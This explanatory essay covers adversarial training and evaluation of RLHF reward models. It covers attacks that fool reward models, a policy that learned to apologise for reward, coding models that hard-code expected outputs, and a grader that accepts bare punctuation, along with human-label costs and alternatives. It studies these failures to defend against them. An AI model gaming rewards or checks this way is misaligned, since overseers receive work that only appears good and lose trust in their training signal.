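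Shang and colleagues found a weaker relationship when they trained four policies against 13 reward models. The correlation between accuracy and the improvement in true reward stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. RewardBench 2 scores predicted the improvement much less well than comparisons on the policy's own training prompts did. The study used another reward model as a proxy for true quality, so the exact figures may not hold for human judgements. The relationship is weak partly because accuracy counts all errors equally, although some do no harm. Underrating a mediocre response can even help, by keeping the policy from settling on it.

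Earlier work had cast doubt on accuracy as a test of reward models. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) reports only a weak positive correlation between accuracy and policy performance. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among the top reward models, scores on the first RewardBench correlate negatively with results in use.

A reward model can also score well on a benchmark and still be easy to attack. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B scored 75.8% on RewardBench 2, but Bukharin and colleagues' annotators confirmed every Adv-RM attack on it that they reviewed. The top model in Malik and colleagues' table, at 84.1%, belongs to the family trained on 26 million comparisons, and models in that family failed against simple edits.

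An average score can hide the errors that matter most. *CriticHack* (2026), a study of reward models that judge robots from images, describes one whose overall score hid poor performance on the cases that optimisation amplifies. It predicts these cases from the optimal policy, which weights responses by e^(r/β). A developer could weight the responses in a labelled test set the same way. With β at 0.1, however, a response that scores one standard deviation higher gets about 22,000 times the weight, so the result would depend on a handful of top-scoring responses. Extra test labels are therefore most useful at the top of the score range.

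### Attacks that played no part in training

Over the years, many defences for image classifiers have passed their designers' tests and failed later ones. The computer security researcher Nicholas Carlini gave an example in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk to AI alignment researchers. The defence had been published at a leading security conference, and its classifier labelled 92% of ordinary pictures correctly. When Carlini ran the designers' own attack on a subset of the pictures, accuracy rose to 100%, although an attack should lower it. He changed one character in the code, which reversed the direction of the attack, and accuracy fell to 5%.

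The designers had tested the defence against an attack that didn't work on it. Adversarial training creates a similar problem even when the attack worked at first, because the model learns to resist that particular attack. Uesato and colleagues replayed the situations in which their agents had failed during training. One humanoid agent no longer fell in any of them, but it still fell in others. A developer who tested only the known failures would have concluded that it never fell. Similarly, training a reward model against one kind of edit often gives little protection against another.

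The developer should reserve some attackers, human or automated, and keep their examples out of the training data. If the developer later trains on those examples, these attackers no longer provide an independent test, and the next check needs new attackers.

The rule of three also applies to attack time. If attackers find failures at a constant average rate and find none in T hours, the average time per failure is above T/3 hours with 95% confidence. Showing that this average exceeds ten hours takes 30 hours of unsuccessful attack. The result holds for those attackers and their methods, but provides little evidence about attackers who think of a new method.

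When an attack nearly always succeeds, the effort it takes is more informative than the success rate. The combined training in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* hardly reduced the success rate of plausible word swaps, but it raised the average number of swaps from 49 to 83.

Carlini expects defences to be harder to evaluate for language models than for image classifiers. He says he can tell within two days whether an image defence works, and doubts that anyone can do this for a language model. Text offers fewer possible inputs than images, which may make defence easier, but he worries that nobody could verify that a defence had succeeded. Reward models are somewhat easier to test than chatbots because they output a number that an attacker can try to raise directly, but a person is often still needed to judge whether the resulting response is bad.

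### Trial policies with human audits

The most direct test is to train a policy against the reward model and have people judge the policy's responses at intervals. This can expose flaws that nobody thought to look for. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to favour responses containing apologies. The policy kept apologising because apologies earned a higher reward, and training collapsed.

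A single audit is not enough, because it may catch only an initial improvement. Overoptimisation usually follows such an improvement, according to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). The decline can also begin early. In a 476-step run described in *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal reasoning model's proxy reward rose from −0.350 at step 15 to −0.088 at step 45, while its accuracy on 84 held-out examples fell from 50% at step 15 to 44% at step 30 and 33% at step 45.

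These audits were small, so the first drop of five answers could easily be chance, and only the drop over all three checkpoints is fairly convincing. A larger test on 320 examples after the full run clearly confirmed the decline, with 141 answers changing from right to wrong and 4 from wrong to right.

Suppose a developer audits the trial policy by comparing its responses with those of the starting policy. Each audit needs about 390 comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the win rate from 60% to 50%. Ten such audits take 3,900 comparisons, or 11,700 labels at three per comparison. Detecting a fall from 60% to 55% takes about 1,500 comparisons per audit. Even if an audit of 390 responses finds no cases of a rare, serious failure, that failure's rate could be as high as about 0.8%, so audits do not replace the larger samples that a strict target requires.

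Trial runs can also show that a score is misleading. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness*, the reward model with the strongest adversarial training had a higher loss on held-out comparisons than the ordinary one, so a developer choosing by that loss would have rejected it. But an AI judge preferred the policies trained against that model.

Even a successful trial is evidence about only one kind of policy and one amount of optimisation, as Ibarz and colleagues found when they reused frozen reward models with new agents. A developer can gain some safety margin by repeating the trial with several random seeds and continuing it past the planned KL budget, auditing until quality falls.

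### Signs of a false pass

Several patterns suggest that a reward model has passed because the test was weak:

- The test attack also supplied the training examples, or is a close variant of the one that did.
- The attack does no better with more attempts or a larger search. A working attack normally gains from extra effort, so the search may be stuck.
- The attack improves the model's accuracy, as in Carlini's demonstration.
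- An AI judge confirms fewer and fewer failures, while people reviewing a sample of the same candidates still find them.
- The trial policy's reward keeps rising, but its audited quality is flat or falling.
- The developer tested after every round and reported the first clean result.

To check a published claim, a reader first needs to know how failure was defined, who judged it, and how many independent prompts were used. The number matters because even zero failures in 50 attempts is compatible with a failure rate of almost 6%. The reader then needs to know where the prompts came from and whether that source resembles what a trained policy would write. For attacks, the reader needs to know which ones were new to the reward model, how large a search they used, and whether the attackers knew how the defence worked and could adapt to it. If the claim concerns policy training, the paper should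 state how far the policy moved and report every seed and checkpoint, since the best checkpoint may come from before the reward model began to fail.

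## Adding up the cost and comparing it with the alternatives

Human work in adversarial training goes into searching for failures, reviewing them and checking the result. The cost of each task depends on who does it. The three budgets below cover the same project done in three ways. In each, the developer runs three rounds, adds 1,000 corrected pairs per round, and then checks once that the reward model badly overrates fewer than 1% of a trial policy's responses. That check takes at least 300 samples, none of them badly overrated, which means at least 900 labels at three per sample.

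### What an hour of work costs

Mercor, which supplies expert contractors to AI developers, claims to pay them $95 an hour on average, according to *Inside the meteoric rise of Mercor*. Rates vary widely. AI Productivity, a website about AI tools, reports that Mercor cut pay on a labelling project for Meta from $21 to $16 an hour in late 2025, while a dermatologist could earn up to $250. Recruiters now advertise $400 an hour for attorneys, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

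Developers pay more than the contractors receive. 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, cites a report by The Information, based on a financial document, that Mercor pays contractors about two thirds of its revenue. The budgets therefore use 1.5 times contractor pay.

- A general annotator earning $20 an hour costs the developer $30, so a label that takes two minutes costs $1.
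- An expert earning $95 costs $142.50, so a five-minute label costs about $12.
- A lawyer earning $400 costs $600, so a 20-minute label costs $200.

The times per label are assumptions, and other vendors may charge a different margin. Each round also takes 20 hours of a researcher's time to set up, at an assumed $150 an hour.

### Three budgets

In the cheapest project, a program makes pairs by following a rule, such as inserting gibberish into good responses. In each round, general annotators check a random sample of 200 of the 1,000 pairs, and each sampled pair gets three labels.

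In the next case, an automated attacker searches for failures and experts review every candidate, again with three labels per candidate. The hit rate is 80%, about the same as the rate Bukharin and colleagues' annotators found for two of the three leading reward models.

In the most expensive case, lawyers attack a reward model that scores legal advice, and other lawyers review what they find. The hit rate is again 80%. The attacking lawyers spend 60 minutes per confirmed failure in the first round, 80 in the second and 100 in the third. Redwood's contractors were much faster, but they only had to alter four sentences about injuries.

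| Cost | Pairs labelled by a rule | Automated search, expert review | Lawyers attack and review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting up the rounds | $9,000 | $9,000 | $9,000 |
| Attackers' time | none | none | $2,400,000 |
| Review | $1,800 | $135,000 | $2,250,000 |
| Final check | $900 | $10,800 | $180,000 |
| Total | $11,700 | $154,800 | $4,839,000 |
| Total per corrected pair | $4 | $52 | $1,613 |

The most expensive project costs about 400 times as much as the cheapest, although each adds the same number of pairs. When a rule supplies the labels, the largest expense is paying the researcher who devises and tests the rule. With automated search, review makes up 87% of the total, so the developer would save most by finding a better attacker or using fewer labels per candidate.

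With lawyers, review is the largest cost in the first round, and attack is the largest in the second and third. Review costs $750,000 in every round, while the cost of attack rises from $600,000 in the first round to $1 million in the third. If each lawyer is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, asking for a third label only when the first two disagree would take an average of 2.18 labels per candidate instead of 3 and save about $615,000 over the three rounds.

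### Changing the hit rate, the rounds and the target

The hit rate and the price per label determine the cost of review. The table gives the cost of 1,000 confirmed failures with three labels per candidate.

| Hit rate | Labels | General annotators | Experts | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3,750 | $3,750 | $45,000 | $750,000 |
| 20% | 15,000 | $15,000 | $180,000 | $3 million |
| 2% | 150,000 | $150,000 | $1.8 million | $30 million |

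Developers can afford a poor attacker if they use general annotators, but not if they need lawyers. The figures in the bottom row are also too low if reviewers often make mistakes, since most of the failures they marked would be false alarms and need a second, more careful review.

More rounds add little to the cost if the hit rate holds. Ten rounds of automated search at 80% would need 37,500 labels, or $450,000 of expert review. If the hit rate instead halves every round as the reward model improves, three rounds cost $315,000 to review, six cost $2.8 million and ten cost $46 million. The last round always accounts for just over half of the total, so a developer in this position should compare the price of the next round with the total so far before paying for it. The cost of the lawyers' project grows more slowly because the attackers' time rises by only 20 minutes per failure each round.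 Doubling the project to six rounds would raise its total from $4.8 million to about $11.3 million.

A stricter target changes only the final check in these budgets, but that can outweigh everything else.

| Highest acceptable failure rate | Pairs labelled by a rule | Automated search, expert review | Lawyers attack and review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $12,000 | $155,000 | $4.8 million |
| 0.1% | $20,000 | $252,000 | $6.5 million |
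| 0.001% | $911,000 | $10.9 million | $185 million |

In the bottom row, checking accounts for more than 97% of the cost in every case. Directing the tests towards likely failures might greatly reduce the cost of checking. If it cut the number of samples by a factor of 14 to 34, as in Uesato and colleagues' simulations, the expert labels for the strictest check would cost between about $320,000 and $770,000 instead of $10.8 million.

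### What developers already spend on human data

Most public figures come from press reports, several of which rely on leaked documents or unnamed people. 茄子 relays that Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. Hornstein and Weinberg, in *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI*, put competitor Handshake's annualised gross revenue from AI training at nearly $1 billion, up from $550 million. Inc. Russia, relaying TechCrunch and its unnamed source, gives $500 million for Micro1, a smaller company, up from $100 million eight months earlier. Annualised figures extrapolate from a recent period, so they may differ from a full year's sales, and gross revenue is not profit because it includes the money that goes to contractors.

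*Feeding the machine*, an article on the data industry, gives a rough estimate from investors and insiders of more than $10 billion for the whole market in 2025. About five companies accounted for the vast majority, which would average roughly $2 billion each. OpenAI's internal forecast was much lower. The company expected to spend $500 million to acquire training data in a single year, and less later on, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report*. The two figures may not count the same things, and neither is audited.

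Even the lower figure, $500 million, is far larger than the cost of either project. The project with automated search would take about 0.03% of it and the lawyers' project about 1%. These shares would be larger for smaller developers. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) relays a Forbes report that the six largest Chinese AI developers together spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms. That averages about $83 million each, and the lawyers' project would take about 6% of that. If a team's whole preference-data budget were $500,000, which Lambert gives as the size of a smaller contract, automated search would take about a third of it and the lawyers' project would cost nearly ten times the budget.

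These totals cover all kinds of human data, so they indicate what developers can afford, not what they spend on attacking reward models. Lambert thinks millions of dollars' worth of purchased data is probably "wasted" and never used in a final model, which he regards as a normal cost of this business. The cost of the automated-search project would be negligible by comparison.

Some buyers also pay prices per item comparable to those in the lawyers' project, where one confirmed failure costs about $1,600. 虎嗅网's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a Chinese business report that cites unnamed insiders, gives prices of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440) for one record of a user's behaviour and about 10,000 yuan (about $1,500) for a record of a complete piece of work. But it also describes developers starting to calculate the return on such purchases. They test whether a dataset improves the model, then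 refuse to deal with suppliers whose data turned out to be a mess. Adversarial data may do badly in these tests if the buyer measures only ordinary accuracy, which barely changed after Adv-RM and after Redwood's training.

Failures of a particular reward model also lack the discount that a vendor can offer on data it sells to several customers. Micro1 sells some of its data this way, with a gross margin of 80% to 90%, according to Inc. Russia. But attacks on one reward model rarely fooled another in Bukharin and colleagues' tests, so a vendor would have few other customers for them.

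### Human work and computing

In a small experiment, human work costs far more than computing. Three rounds of Adv-RM on models with 8 billion parameters would require about $1,300 of additional computing at $2 per GPU-hour, less than 1% of the $154,800 for the human work. The computing cost grows with model size, but the time a person takes to read a response does not. With models 100 times as large and the same amount of training text, computing would cost roughly $130,000, about as much as the human work.

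The largest developers are well past that point. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, according to its IPO filing. Tom's Hardware estimates in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that at least $5.93 billion of this went on training, research and internal use. At that rate, the lawyers' project would cost as much as three and a half hours of Anthropic's research computing, and the automated-search project as much as seven minutes. OpenAI expected to spend more than $9 billion on training in 2025 and possibly $19 billion in 2026, according to projections reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI has reportedly misjudged its cash burn by $80 billion*.

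Inc. Russia reports that some researchers think spending on data could one day equal spending on computing, but it was still far from doing so by 2026. Anthropic alone spent almost as much on computing in half a year as all developers together are roughly estimated to have spent on human data in 2025. Money is therefore rarely the obstacle for a large developer. Waiting several weeks for labels may matter more if it leaves expensive hardware idle or delays a product launch.

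### Optimising less

A developer can avoid many of a reward model's errors by training the policy less, either with a stronger KL penalty or by stopping early. Neither method requires corrected pairs. Stopping well before 200 nats would have avoided the worst damage in the first round of Wolf and colleagues' experiment.

A smaller KL budget limits how much the policy can improve. Under the ceiling that Aouad and colleagues derived, reducing the budget from 10 nats to 6 lowers the largest possible gain by more than a fifth. *IR3* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which KL penalties often made RLHF perform worse. Even a small budget may not prevent rare failures from becoming common, since a shift of less than half a nat can be enough.

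Deciding when to stop also takes human work. Ten audits that can each detect a ten-point fall in the win rate would cost about $140,000 in expert labels, nearly as much as the whole project with automated search. A developer who runs both would pay less than the sum of the two costs, because the failures found in each audit can also be used as training data.

### Using several reward models

Another option is to train an ensemble of several reward models on the same comparisons and reward the policy cautiously when they disagree. The developer can use the lowest of their scores, or subtract a penalty from the average:

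cautious reward = average score − λ × variance of the scores

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose three reward models give one response scores of 3, 3 and −3, and another response scores of 1, 1 and 1. Both sets average 1, but their variances are 8 and 0, so with λ at 0.1 the rewards are 0.2 and 1. Using the lowest score as the reward would give −3 and 1.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* found that this kind of caution removed nearly all overoptimisation from best-of-n sampling, as judged by a gold reward model. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found that ensembles worked better when their reward models were pretrained separately than when they differed only in fine-tuning, but neither kind eliminated reward hacking, because the members made similar errors. In Wolf and colleagues' experiment, combining reward models from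 different rounds helped only with the larger of the two sizes.

Ensembles need no new labels, but each member has to be trained and then run on every response, which Beigi and colleagues note can be quite costly for large language models. An ensemble also misses any response that all its members overrate. Adv-RM misses these responses too, so people would still have to find them even if the two methods were combined.

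### Programs and rubrics in place of labels

For some tasks, such as mathematics and coding, a program can check the response, so the developer needs no reward model. Lambert gives an example of preference data that can be made without an expert. A developer asks a model for a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with "g", then asks again without that condition. The developer then uses the first poem as the preferred response to the full request and the second as the rejected one. He reports meaningful improvements in instruction-following and mathematics from this kind of data.

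People write the checks instead of judging responses. Suppose an expert needs five hours to write and test the checks for one coding task. At $142.50 an hour, this costs about $710, as much as expert labels for 20 comparisons at three labels each. A policy may attempt the task thousands of times, so the checks soon become cheaper than expert labels.

But the policy will then exploit errors in the check. 虎嗅网 reports that OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a public test of coding ability, after an inspection of 138 problems found substantial faults in 59.4% of them. OpenAI had chosen problems that models often failed, so the share in the whole benchmark is probably lower. However, the benchmark had been through human review, which most training tasks don't get. Training wastes effort when a check rejects good solutions, and the policy learns to produce bad ones if the check accepts them,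 as when a coding model hard-codes the expected outputs.

Rubrics extend this approach to tasks that a program can't check. An expert writes the criteria for a good answer, and a language model applies them to each response. According to *Inside the meteoric rise of Mercor*, Mercor's experts write such rubrics, and engineers use them to grade responses and flag failures. At an hour of expert work per rubric, rubrics for 1,000 prompts would cost $142,500, close to the whole automated-search budget, but each rubric could grade any number of responses.

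How much a rubric helps depends on which responses its writer considered. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, refining rubrics on very good responses instead of good ones raised the win rate by about three percentage points. Rubrics also leave the grader open to attack. GPT-4o, for example, accepted bare punctuation marks as correct answers. A developer who replaces a reward model with a rubric and a grader therefore still needs to search for high-scoring bad responses and have someone judge them.

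Developers are nonetheless moving in this direction. 虎嗅网 describes demand shifting from simple labels to tasks, simulated environments and the programs that verify results. According to 茄子, Mercor announced in July 2026 that it was buying Deeptune, a startup that designs such environments, and some researchers think these environments could replace human feedback in certain cases. Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown, and that many new teams leave out human data altogether because collecting it is so much trouble.

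### Repairing the policy after training

The method in *IR3* corrects a policy that has exploited its reward model, without changing the reward model. Beigi and colleagues first reconstruct a reward that would explain how RLHF changed the policy. They train a new network to distinguish one response the policy gave after RLHF from several it gave to the same prompt before RLHF. The network therefore gives higher scores to responses that RLHF made more likely.

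They then split each score into contributions from separate features of the response. To find the features behind reward hacking, they calculate

H = (average contribution on known hacked responses − usual average) / usual standard deviation

and flag a feature if H is above 2 and the feature raises the score on hacked responses. For example, if a feature usually adds 0.2 to the score, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and adds 0.5 on hacked responses, H is 3. Further training then ignores or penalises the flagged features. Beigi and colleagues report that this significantly reduced reward hacking while keeping the model's other capabilities within 3% of their original level.

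The method requires little human feedback because it needs only a small set of hacked responses for each kind of failure. Since it depends on these examples, it can't correct a kind of failure that nobody has found. It would suit a developer who discovers one problem late in training better than one who wants assurance that a reward model is sound.

### Asking people about every response

The oldest alternative is to drop the reward model and have people judge the policy's responses throughout training. This removes the reward model's errors but leaves the annotators' own. For example, the annotators in Ziegler et al.'s study would still have rewarded summaries that copied whole sentences.

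It also gives up the savings that reward models are meant to provide. One label for each of the two million episodes in Ziegler and colleagues' training would cost $2 million with general annotators, $24 million with experts and $400 million with lawyers. Adversarial training would cost as much only if it went very badly, because two million labels are enough to confirm more than 500,000 failures at a hit rate of 80% and three labels per candidate.

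Some newer methods, of which direct preference optimisation (DPO) is the best known, train the policy directly on a fixed set of comparisons. DPO removes the separate reward model without requiring people to judge every response. But as Beigi and colleagues point out, it still defines an implicit reward tied to the policy's own probabilities. That reward generalises from the same limited data, so it can be wrong in the same ways as a separate reward model, and the developer has no separate model to attack and correct.

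### When the expense is minor, substantial or out of reach

Reviewing enough candidates to confirm one failure costs less than $4 with general annotators at a hit rate of 80%, and $30,000 with lawyers at a hit rate of 2%. If the target is no stricter than about one failure in 1,000, the expense is minor when a rule or an ordinary annotator can recognise the failures, or when experts review the output of a good automated attacker. Any developer that can buy ordinary preference data can afford the feedback in these cases.

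The cost becomes substantial when experts have to search for adversarial examples as well as review them. A few million dollars is a small part of a leading developer's data budget but more than many smaller teams spend on all their preference data. Those teams would do better to limit optimisation, use ensembles, and save their expert labels for the failures that remain.

The cost can be too high even for large developers when the acceptable failure rate is very low and labels are expensive, as in the $185 million project above, unless directed testing works as well for reward models as it did for simulated robots. It can also be too high when too few people are able to judge the work.

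Most professions have a large supply of experts. About 30,000 professionals work on Mercor's platform each week, and Scale AI, another data company, claims to have more than 700,000 graduates, according to beSpacific. The lawyers' project would take about 8,000 hours, or a year of full-time work for four lawyers. If the reward model instead scored research in a field that only 50 people in the world understand, the same project would take each of them about four weeks of full-time work. If the hit rate fell to 2%, review alone would take each of them a year and a half. Higher pay could attract more of their time, but it could not produce more experts during a training run.

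When no available reviewer can tell a good answer from a convincing bad one, additional labels are worth little at any price. A developer has to make the task easier to judge before paying for more review, for example by breaking an answer into steps that people can check or by having another AI system point out possible errors.
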